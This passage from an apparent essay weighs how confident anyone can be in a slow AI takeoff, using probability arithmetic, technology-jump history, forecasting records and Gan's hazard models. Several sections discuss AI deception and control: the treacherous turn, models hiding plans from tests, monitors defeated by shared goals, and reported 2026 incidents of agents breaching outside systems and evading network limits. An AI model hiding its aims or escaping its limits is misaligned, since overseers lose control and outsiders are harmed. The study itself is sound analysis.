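where "P(fast | sound)" means the probability of a fast takeoff given that the argument is sound. In the catastrophe example, suppose the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

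Now take somebody with an argument that leaves only a 0.1 per cent chance of a fast takeoff if it is sound. They are 90 per cent sure that it is. Without the argument they would put the chance at 20 per cent, which is within the range that the published modelling supports. Their probability of a fast takeoff should be

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0209

or about 2.1 per cent. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. To be 99 per cent sure of a slow takeoff on these figures, they would need the chance of a flaw to be no more than about 4.5 per cent. The next table shows the largest chance of a flaw they can allow for different levels of confidence.

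| Chance of a fast takeoff if the argument is flawed | To be 95% sure of slow | To be 99% sure | To be 99.5% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | any | 18% | 8% |
| 10% | 49% | 9% | 4% |
| 20% | 25% | 4.5% | 2% |
| 40% | 12% | 2.3% | 1% |

So someone can doubt the argument a good deal and still be 95 per cent sure that takeoff will be slow, but they can't be 99 per cent sure unless they would put the chance of a fast takeoff at 1 per cent or less even without the argument. In that case, they can be 99 per cent sure however shaky the argument is. The formula doesn't determine what probability to give a fast takeoff without the argument, and much of the dispute about takeoff is about that probability.

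To show how common flaws are in scientific papers, Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals in which about six papers in 100,000 were later retracted. The study estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is a minimum, since not every flawed paper is retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. When an estimated probability is very small, even a slight chance of error in the estimate can be much larger than the probability itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about a physicist who spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particle collider would cause a black-hole disaster.

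Ord and colleagues suggest checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately, because a serious mistake in any of them can ruin the result. Somebody equally sure of all three would have to be about 98.5 per cent sure of each to keep the chance of a flaw below 4.5 per cent. One claim that can be checked this way is that r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort, is below one. The theory is that research gets harder as it advances, the model is the formula that links r to the length of each doubling, and the calculations are the estimates of r from past research. Those estimates ran from 0.8 to 3.5 for different kinds of software, and a disputed correction for computing power could halve them. It is hard to see how anybody could be 98.5 per cent sure of the calculations.

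Well-tested theories can mislead people too. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, recounts how physicists thought a Nobel-winning theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1987 they had a material that superconducted above 90 kelvin.

A second argument for slow takeoff helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and the chance of a fast takeoff is 0.1 per cent if at least one is sound. There is only a 1 per cent chance that both are flawed, so the overall chance of a fast takeoff falls to 0.3 per cent. But arguments for slow takeoff tend to share assumptions, such as that AIs doing research will meet the same obstacles as human researchers. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared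 assumption is wrong in a way that undermines both arguments, the overall chance rises to 1.3 per cent.

### How often technologies jump

We can look for a fallback figure in the history of other technologies. AI Impacts (2015) studied how often they improve in sudden jumps, and its researchers eventually examined 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of a message across the Atlantic. They extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, then measured how many years ahead of it each new record came. They called a jump large if it equalled at least a century of progress at the old rate, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible extension of the trend.

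Ten events caused large, robust jumps. Explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The others include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one such jump.

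The study gives two very different base rates for AI. A trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, robust jump in any one year, or about 1 per cent over a decade, but these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all progress. The yearly rate is useful for predicting whether AI will jump next year. But takeoff is a particular stretch of progress, and the question is whether it will be sudden whenever it happens, so the 14 per cent is more relevant.

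This figure is probably too high, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and it calls its results a loose upper bound. Of 16 trends in the features of products, such as the size of ships, 11 had a large jump, but none of the six trends in how well a product did its main job had one. Neither did the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition. Companies are trying hard to improve how well their AI systems do their main job, so this supports people who expect gradual progress. But six trends are very few. If two in five such trends had large jumps, a sample of six would contain none about one time in twenty.

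A century's worth of progress is also more than a fast takeoff needs. Davidson and Houlden's results suggested that three to ten years' worth of AI progress might be enough, and 16 of the 38 trends had a robust jump of at least ten years. A fast takeoff might not even show up as a jump. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which climbs ever more steeply towards infinity at a fixed date. Recursive self-improvement could likewise take AI far beyond people in a few months along a smooth curve. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at some point, though she warned that somebody should check this before relying on it.

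Given this history, a reasonable starting estimate for the probability of a fast takeoff is somewhere below 14 per cent. That allows for 95 per cent confidence in a slow takeoff, but the data are too limited to justify starting at 99 per cent.

### Which past cases count

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued for several days about whether AI would improve gradually, and much of the argument was about which past cases AI resembles.

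Christiano thinks that when many people work hard to improve something, they find a long series of small improvements and use each as soon as it is worthwhile. An AI that could transform the world would therefore come after a slightly worse one that could do nearly the same. If some system could improve itself out of control within a day, another system would have been able to do so in a month years earlier.

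Yudkowsky replied that a small change in design can have an enormous effect. Chimps have nearly all of the brain design that people have, but far less than a tenth of people's impact on the world. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its business. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but keeps growing if each is 1.001 times the size.

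Christiano answered that evolution was not optimising for useful technology, so the gap between chimps and people is weak evidence about what engineers will do. He thought AlphaGo had beaten earlier Go programs by so much because a large laboratory had taken over a problem that individual programmers used to work on. He expected that by the time AI is close to transforming the world, companies will be investing trillions of dollars in it and will have left no easy gains for a newcomer. Yudkowsky thought important inventions often come from outside the well-funded approaches, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did. He accepted that AGI might come from the well-funded approach, but thought anyone who claimed to know this beforehand had to explain how they knew.

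The Wright brothers are now a weaker comparison because companies have put so much money into AI since then. The nuclear pile is harder to dismiss, because r crossing one has the same effect however much people invest. Even the smooth acceleration Christiano described can end quickly. In it, AI research takes twelve months to double its pace, then six, then three. If that pattern continued, the first two doublings would take 18 months and all the rest would fit into the next six months. Someone could therefore agree with him about everything and still not be 99 per cent sure that takeoff will last for years.

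The two men also looked for events they could bet on, but found few that would come before takeoff itself. A participant in a later online discussion proposed a test based on revenue. If AI improves gradually, companies should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year from it before growth becomes explosive. If takeoff is sudden, it could begin when annual revenue is anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step in that range assumed equally likely. Each step that passes without a takeoff is then evidence for the gradual view. Someone who started with a 30 per cent chance of a sudden takeoff would be down to 12.5 per cent when revenue reached $100 billion a year, 5 per cent at about $1.8 trillion and 1 per cent at about $7 trillion.

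Another participant rejected the whole procedure. He said a belief in fast takeoff implies nothing about the revenue of earlier systems, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly a radioactive element decays. Even if we accept the test, it doesn't justify 99 per cent confidence until AI revenue is in the trillions. It also uses Christiano's economic sense of "slow", so we can't learn from it how long the last stretch would take.

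### The forecasters' record

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one event on which they could compare forecasts: the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that in late 2021, after looking up old problems and medal cutoffs, Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on it, said at least 16 per cent. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

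Both men had thought it unlikely. If their views had seemed equally credible beforehand, this result would make Yudkowsky's twice as credible as Christiano's, because Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a reason not to put too much weight on the result. The five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. With a different mix of problems, the same systems might have missed gold.

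Christiano also guessed in 2021 that Codex, an early OpenAI coding assistant, would quickly reach a value of less than $10 million a year and then double annually, which implies at most about $320 million a year by 2026. By August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using about $600 worth of coding assistance a day. At that rate, about 2,100 people working 250 days a year would account for the whole $320 million, so the guess was almost certainly far too low.

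Both forecasts expected too little, as Wilbur Wright's and Enrico Fermi's did. But two forecasts from one conversation are a small sample, and people have also expected too much. In a well-known model from 1960 that extrapolated the growth of the world's population, the population became infinite by 2026. The errors about AI were also about how soon something would happen, and a person can be wrong about that but right about how long takeoff will last.

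No realistic track record could show that somebody deserves to be trusted at 99 per cent. A forecaster whose confident predictions come true 95 per cent of the time has a better than one in three chance of getting 20 out of 20 right. They would have to be right 59 times in a row before luck became an unlikely explanation (less than a one in twenty chance). Takeoff will happen at most once, so nobody can build up such a record on it.

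### Is fast takeoff the extraordinary claim?

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the people who predict explosive growth are the ones who need strong evidence. He is willing to assume that AI may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that it will then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so most defenders of the hypothesis assume growth faster than exponential. In a model by Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

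Thorstad calls such claims extraordinary, by which he means that they have a low prior probability, the probability one would give them before seeing the specific evidence. Until somebody produces very strong evidence, he thinks people should give them little credence. He has four further reasons for expecting growth to slow down:

- Good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The problem lies in the pond, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it.
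- One bottleneck is enough to slow everything down. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up enormously and the rest doesn't, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast.
- Growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- Intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. Exponential growth in computing has brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and predicting the shapes of proteins. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years.

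He then argues that the best-known philosophical defences don't overcome these reasons. David Chalmers had claimed that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that a small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led Turing to invent a computer, while the average person invents nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of a field, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that growth would continue through many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Bostrom had suggested, among other things, that the first computer emulation of a human brain could be followed by a series of quick improvements. Thorstad finds that plausible, but sees no reason to think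 the improvements would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence.

This is a strong case against growth by many orders of magnitude. It is weaker against a fast takeoff, which may need only three to ten years' worth of ordinary AI progress. Thorstad says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. His bottleneck example also leaves plenty of room for a fast takeoff. If AI research became ten times as fast and no faster, it would make three years of progress in under four months.

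Diminishing returns don't establish that takeoff will be slow either, because r already accounts for them. Thorstad's own example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell to an eighteenth of its initial level, so companies needed about 18 times as much research to keep up the pace. That is only about four doublings of research effort, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. This implies an r of roughly 5, and a feedback loop accelerates when r is above one. A feedback loop in chips would still be slow, because factories take years to build, but the example shows that research productivity can fall a long way while r stays above one.

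### What a burden of proof can settle

A burden of proof determines who has to produce evidence and what everyone else should assume in the meantime. That may be a good rule for a court or a debate, but it isn't a way to set a probability. If the arguments for a fast takeoff all fail, we return to the prior probability that takeoff will be fast, which isn't zero.

Suppose that what people have learned about AI research since 2025 is five times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it isn't. A prior of 0.1 per cent then becomes 0.5 per cent, a prior of 1 per cent becomes about 5, and a prior of 10 per cent becomes 36. The factor of five is invented, but the example shows how much the result depends on the prior, which in turn depends on how we define a fast takeoff. Few people would give a prior above 1 per cent to a thousandfold rise in intelligence within months. For three to ten years'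 worth of progress within months, once AI does the research, a prior closer to 10 per cent is defensible given the history of other technologies. Someone could also argue that 99 per cent certainty about an unprecedented technology is the extraordinary claim, but calling either side's claim extraordinary adds no evidence.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers who warned that the space shuttle *Challenger* might be unsafe had no large statistical trials to cite, but their managers still had to decide whether to launch. People who must decide today whether to fund control research are in a similar position.

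A careful person can reach 95 per cent confidence in a slow takeoff. They might start with a low prior on a fast one, and believe that computing power, training time and diminishing returns will each slow progress and that there is some chance governments or executives will intervene. To reach 99 per cent, they would also have to be nearly certain that this reasoning contains no serious mistake, even though published estimates of r fall on both sides of one.

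People who are confident of a fast takeoff face the same difficulty. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is symmetric for very high estimates. Suppose somebody is 80 per cent sure that an argument is sound, and the argument, if sound, makes a fast takeoff 99 per cent likely. If they would otherwise put the probability at 20 per cent, their overall probability should be 83 per cent. This large correction doesn't change what they should do, because every measure in the earlier table was worthwhile at probabilities well below 83 per cent. For somebody confident of a slow takeoff, the correction from 0.1 to 2.1 per cent is enough to justify the small research programme, which broke even at 0.5 per cent.

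## Would a slow takeoff leave enough time?

Somebody can be nearly certain that takeoff will be slow and still expect people to lose control of AI, because even a slow takeoff may be too short for the work that control requires. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people solve the control problem in time in 80 per cent of slow takeoffs and 20 per cent of fast ones. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of a slow takeoff should then put the overall chance of success at

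0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

or 77 per cent. At 99 per cent confidence, the same sum gives 79.4 per cent. Getting from 95 to 99 per cent takes much better arguments, and it improves the outlook by only 2.4 percentage points.

Most of the remaining danger comes from slow takeoffs. At 95 per cent confidence in a slow takeoff, the chance of failure is 23 per cent, and 19 of those 23 points come from slow takeoffs in which people ran out of time or wasted it. At 99 per cent confidence, slow takeoffs account for 19.8 of the 20.6 points. Raising the success rate in slow takeoffs from 80 to 83 per cent would therefore lower the estimated chance of failure more than the extra confidence does, and it would also reduce the actual risk, which greater confidence alone does not.

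By the break-even formula, even someone certain of a slow takeoff can find early work on the control problem worth doing if it would help a little. Whether it can help depends on how much time a slow takeoff leaves.

### A long takeoff with a short end

A slow takeoff leaves enough time only if it lasts longer than the remaining work on control. Suppose takeoff could last 2, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the work left when it begins could take 1, 4, 8 or 16 years. If every combination is equally likely, takeoff outlasts the work in 10 cases out of 16. Every takeoff in this example is slow, so even someone certain of a slow takeoff would face a 37.5 per cent chance of running out of time. Early work that shortened the remaining task by four years would raise the number of successes to 12. Hanson, who expects problems to become apparent in time for a larger effort, would reply that later funding could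 also shorten the task, so early work would save less time.

The example treats all years as equally useful, but they may not be. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, the population of a Mars colony doubles every twenty years. The colonists first think about overpopulation after about 523 years, eight years before the planet is full. If they need 40 years to prepare, they have to start when Mars is a quarter full, or when it is 3 per cent full and looks almost empty if they need 100.

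AI could also spend most of a long takeoff at the low end of its ability range. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, the second half of the climb in ability takes only about three months. He also tests a 36-month takeoff, where the second half would take about four months by his equations. Nearly 17 of the 18 extra months come in the first half, when the systems are least like the ones people most need to control.

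The last stretch is so short because research in the 36-month takeoff is about 80 times as fast at the end as at the beginning. A takeoff slowed by a bottleneck that got worse as AI improved would leave more time near the end. So anyone who relies on a slow takeoff needs a view about which part of it will be slow.

### When good behaviour is weak evidence

People would spend much of a slow takeoff testing AI systems, but Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reason to doubt how much they could learn from those tests. In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well until it is strong enough to act against people, which requires it to understand its situation, plan ahead and hide its plan. Weak systems can't do this, so they may behave well simply because they have no plan to hide, but a stronger system's equally good behavior may be part of such a plan.

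Suppose a developer initially sees a 10 per cent chance that a system is hiding something, and has a test that would catch half of such systems. If the system passes, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If it passes ten such tests, each with different weaknesses, the chance falls to about one in 9,000. But if a system that can fool one of the tests can fool them all, ten passes provide no more evidence than one, and the chance stays at about 5 per cent. Extra years of testing help only if people use them to find tests with different weaknesses.

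A July 2026 essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, offers a more hopeful reading of current systems. Its author, who has ties to OpenAI and Harvard, accepts that these systems lie, disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, but argues that the failures usually relate to the task. A model may follow the letter of an instruction and ignore its purpose, or break an obvious rule to get the task done. The essay calls this "bounded misalignment". It finds little evidence that models pretend to do one job while pursuing an unrelated goal.

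If that is right, developers can use AI systems to monitor each other. A model doing a task and a model checking it would have different instructions and no shared secret goal, so adding checks would catch more failures. Developers could also use a monitor stronger than the model it watches. If the models did share a secret goal, extra monitors would be useless.

As evidence that this is more than a symptom of weakness, the essay cites an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of the model's reasoning ran to 125 pages, so it could evidently carry out a long plan. But a model that can make long plans doesn't necessarily have secret ones, and a model skilled at hiding them would look the same as one with none. The essay doesn't rule out scheming in more capable systems. It recommends monitoring models throughout training so that developers can catch scheming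 when it first emerges, before the model gets good at it. This approach depends on models going through a stage when they try to deceive people and do it badly. A slow takeoff makes that stage more likely to last long enough for somebody to notice.

### Steps that have to come in order

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has argued against leaving safety work until the "endgame", the last stretch before AGI. One difficulty is that researchers can't do every step of that work in parallel.

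A control problem might need six steps in order, each with eight months of thinking followed by a four-month experiment. People would need six years to solve it. With AI assistants that think ten times as fast, each step would take 4.8 months and all six would take about 29 months. No number of assistants could bring the total below 24 months, because the experiments alone take that long. A three-year takeoff would leave seven months to spare, but a two-year takeoff would end before the problem was solved. If people had completed two of the steps before the takeoff began, the other four would take about 19 months, and two years would be enough.

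Slow experiments are one of the main reasons to expect a slow takeoff, but they would probably delay work on the control problem even more. A developer can find out in an afternoon whether a new system writes better software than the old one, while directly testing whether a system stays honest through a year of unsupervised work takes a year. Researchers may find quicker substitutes for tests like that, and finding them is a good use of early work because it would shorten every later step. Without them, anyone who expects slow experiments to delay takeoff should expect them to delay a solution to the control problem as well.

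### How a small lead can grow

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, has argued that even in a "soft", or slow, takeoff, one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everybody else. A company three months ahead of its rivals normally has a slightly better product, but if progress speeds up, the same lead can mean a much more capable one.

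We can estimate the size of this effect with Gan's equations. The table shows how far ahead a company with a constant three-month lead would be, as a share of the whole climb.

| Length of takeoff | Gap three months after the leader starts | Gap when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4% | 51% |
| 36 months | 1% | 42% |

Doubling the length of takeoff shrinks the lead at first but hardly changes it at the end. Many companies could look evenly matched for most of a three-year takeoff and still be far apart when it finished. This undermines Hanson's expectation that an AI that went wrong would face many others of similar ability, although a large gap on a scale of ability doesn't prove that the leader could overpower the rest.

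The calculation also assumes that nobody catches up by copying. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two rival countries, one of them six months behind, and assumes that ideas spreading from the leader account for about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. On those assumptions, the follower closes about a tenth of the gap every month just by learning from the leader. Copying makes a decisive advantage less likely, but gives the leader another reason to hurry. If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in a year, so the leader could spend at most about a year on safety without losing its lead.

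### Do failures arrive early enough to fix?

Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano and others give the main reply to this. They expect progress to be gradual enough that the important failures will appear first in weaker systems, where they do limited damage and people can learn from them. These early failures must still do enough damage to make companies and governments act.

In an invented example from an online discussion, a company adapts a language model to take restaurant orders. Customers discover that the system gives them free food if they mention a recent break-up. Two days later the trick still works, losses have reached millions of dollars, and people take over the tills. After a few months, engineers find the cause. During training, the system could influence tips but not prices, so it learned to value tips a hundred times as much as other money. It gives away food because customers who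 feel guilty about free food tip well. Safety researchers recognise the more general danger that a system may keep its abilities in a new setting but not the goal its makers intended. The story spreads through the leading AI companies.

A sceptic can say that this isn't the failure people fear from superintelligent AI. A defender can answer that the feared failure is unlikely, that it will also appear before superintelligence, or that a milder version will appear first and researchers will see what it implies. The third answer is the most useful for problems such as deception, because researchers could learn from a weak system's clumsy lies what to look for in a strong one.

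Even so, the engineers in the story need several months. That is a short time at the stage the defender chose, when the system was weak and the economy was still growing at about 4 per cent a year. But the whole second half of Gan's climb lasts only that long. Companies might also settle for a patch that only hides the fault, or decide that the system erred because it wasn't clever enough and build a cleverer one. The defender's optimism depended heavily on the takeoff being slow. He recalled putting the chance of disaster in a fast takeoff at something like 80 per cent, the failure rate assumed at the start of this section.

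People could also misuse the argument. If they expect every serious failure to give an early warning, they may treat the absence of warnings as evidence that the next system is safe to release. The same discussion included the example of a company that reasons this way about a much larger model, and the defender thought this quite likely to happen. He said he would probably have made a similar argument himself, though the stakes might call for more caution. If failures do usually come early, the absence of warnings is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence against a kind of failure that less capable systems couldn't have shown.

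Small steps don't remove the danger by themselves. If a company releases fifty successive models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39 per cent. Gradual progress helps if the lessons from each model make the next one safer. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* makes a similar argument about AI systems that help to build their successors. Misalignment will probably grow or shrink with each generation rather than stay constant. Over twenty generations, shrinking by 10 per cent each time would leave about an eighth of the original misalignment, while growing by 10 per cent each time would leave nearly seven times as much. The essay expresses optimism that developers can make misalignment shrink, and says this will probably take effort and investment more than new discoveries, but that it remains to be seen.

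### The warnings of 2026

The events of 2026 partially test whether early failures lead to repairs. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into another company's systems. That company disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although all were supposed to be working in isolation. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

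Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external security evaluations and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got round a restriction on network access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported at the end of the month that the company had shelved a successor to Astra planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay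 within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Much of this is what we would expect if Shah is right. The failures came from systems too weak to do irreversible harm, and companies gave up time and revenue in response. METR judged that the agents in the July attack seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. That was a bad way to approach the task, but it was related to the task, so it fits the idea of bounded misalignment.

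Detection and repair went less well. An outside victim raised the alarm in one case, and in another about three months passed between the earliest incident and its disclosure. About three weeks after the largest training run went ahead, the September agent also got past barriers its developer had relied on, though it may not have had the same fault as the July agents. The cooperation among hundreds of supposedly isolated agents is also a problem for any plan in which AI systems monitor each other. However, those agents were all taking the same test, and a monitor with different instructions might not have joined them.

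The broader pause in September came about ten weeks after the July attack. That is quick by the standards of most industries, but ten weeks would take up most of the second half of the climb in Gan's 18-month takeoff. Each company also chose its own pause, which did not bind its competitors.

### What Gan's models say about the time needed

In papers from October and November 2026, Gan puts the contest between safety research and AI progress into equations. He treats a permanent loss of control as a hazard, meaning the rate per month at which it happens if it hasn't happened already:

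hazard = (danger of running the current system + danger of advancing to the next) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows with research. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger from the current system and from every later one. Slowing down gives researchers longer to build up S before each advance, but it also keeps dangerous systems running for longer.

Gan takes his main inputs from an example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40 per cent. These inputs are judgements rather than measurements. Gan adds his own assumption by modelling the regime as a 12-month pause for safety research at the start of takeoff. He calculates that each month of research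 must remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger to lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. On the same assumptions, a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August would lower it only from 75 to about 74 per cent.

In Gan's model, the combined hazard from three companies must stay below a ceiling of just under 5 per cent a month. To achieve this, researchers must make the final system about 57 times less dangerous than it would be without their work, which takes at least 17.2 months even if all computing power goes to safety. Thirty months might therefore be enough, and Gan allows that long by adding the year a rival would need to catch up to the 18 months that takeoff would last at full speed. But if safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the minimum rises to about 34 months, and no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the 30-month limit. If the research achieves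 nothing, stretching takeoff to 30 months by restricting AI research raises the risk by about 5 percentage points, because people are exposed to dangerous systems for longer.

How long takeoff lasts also depends on competition. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each gain from finishing first but take into account only a third of the danger they create. Their takeoff lasts 18 months, but a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months. If one company slowed down alone, the others would slow only part of the way. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in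 this model it doesn't slow the race.

The strength of this result follows partly from Gan's assumptions. At the racing speed he assumes, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard over the takeoff by about 0.083. A company that was impatient and disregarded two-thirds of the danger, but had no wish to finish first, would refuse the extra month only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075. The rest of the companies' reluctance to delay has to come from their wish to finish first, and Gan sets the strength of that wish so that they race at the speed he has assumed.

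He repeats the calculations for a technology that would take 36 months at full speed, which he describes as a slow case.

| Policy | If full speed takes 18 months | If full speed takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Racing at full speed | 18 months, 75% risk | 36 months, 75% risk |
| Common rule that may delay takeoff by a year | 30 months, 47% risk | 48 months, 43% risk |
| Common rule with no deadline | 69 months, 6% risk | 84 months, 4% risk |

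In each column, a longer takeoff is much safer. But a 30-month takeoff in which companies have slowed down carries a 47 per cent risk, while a 36-month takeoff in which the technology is simply slower carries 75 per cent. This is because Gan keeps the 75 and 40 per cent figures fixed when he doubles the length, and adjusts the danger of each system to match. So we can't use the comparison to judge whether a naturally slow takeoff would be safer. To judge that, one would have to keep the danger of each system the same and let the overall risk change.

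With the risk fixed in this way, the extra 18 months help less than one might expect. For any policy to meet both limits, the productivity of safety research must be at least 57 per cent of Gan's central figure in the 18-month case and 50 per cent in the 36-month case. The longer takeoff allows more time for safety work but also requires more of it, because the final system is more dangerous before protection. One policy that meets the limits devotes a year entirely to safety and then resumes development at the original pace, with all spare computing power going to safety. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services in the 18-month case and 43 per cent in the 36-month case, because they get nothing until takeoff ends.

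In the model of rival countries, pauses are less effective when the technology is slower. If both countries pause for three years, Gan finds a 2.3 per cent risk of catastrophe in the 18-month case and 10.3 per cent in the 36-month case. Most of the 10.3 per cent comes from the country that is behind, whose safety research he assumes to be half as productive as the leader's. If only the leader pauses, the risk is 29 per cent in the 18-month case and 49 per cent in the 36-month case.

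An agreement to pause may not last three years. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it could catch up. The leader would have 12 months to respond at the start, but less than six after two years. The cost of monitoring rises until the agreement is no longer worth keeping, which happens after about 19 months in both cases.

People who reject the 75 per cent figure can substitute their own. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25 per cent chance of AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 per cent. Lower figures make the problem less alarming but don't change how productive safety research must be, because Gan lowers the ceiling on monthly danger in the same proportion. Nobody has measured how productive safety research actually is, so nobody knows whether solving the control problem would take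 17 months of takeoff, 34, or longer than any takeoff is likely to last.

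## Should a small probability of fast takeoff carry so much weight?

With the invented figures used earlier, a 0.5 per cent chance of fast takeoff is enough to justify a small research programme. Many people distrust any argument for action that depends on such an unlikely event, because the same reasoning seems to justify almost anything if the stakes are large enough.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned this worry into a story. Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises in return to come back tomorrow and use magic to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will do this, and the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days,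 which makes Pascal's expected gain nearly 100 days. Pascal always chooses whatever has the highest expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

The mugger wins because he can always promise a prize large enough to outweigh whatever probability Pascal names. The stakes in the earlier calculations were limited, because they included only people alive today. Suppose the mugger threatened to kill all 8 billion of them, and Pascal valued each life at $10 million and gave the threat the same 1 in 10 quadrillion chance. Pascal should then pay no more than $8 to prevent it.

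The objection has more force against people who count everyone who might ever live. If that is a million times as many people as are alive now, the 0.5 per cent threshold falls to 1 in 200 million, and no argument for slow takeoff could be good enough to meet it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* updates the story with a stranger in a pub who asks for a pint, arguing from the minute chance that an everyday act will affect the whole future of humanity. Someone who finds his argument absurd can still accept the thresholds that count only people alive now.

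### Ignoring very small probabilities

An obvious defence against the mugger is to treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, a year after he posed what became the St Petersburg paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the standard version, in which somebody flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize starts at $2 and doubles with each flip after the first. The expected prize is infinite, but the player has a three in four chance of winning no more than $4.

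*Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists several exact cutoffs that later writers proposed. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended using a cutoff in 2019, suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the choice is "subjective within reason".

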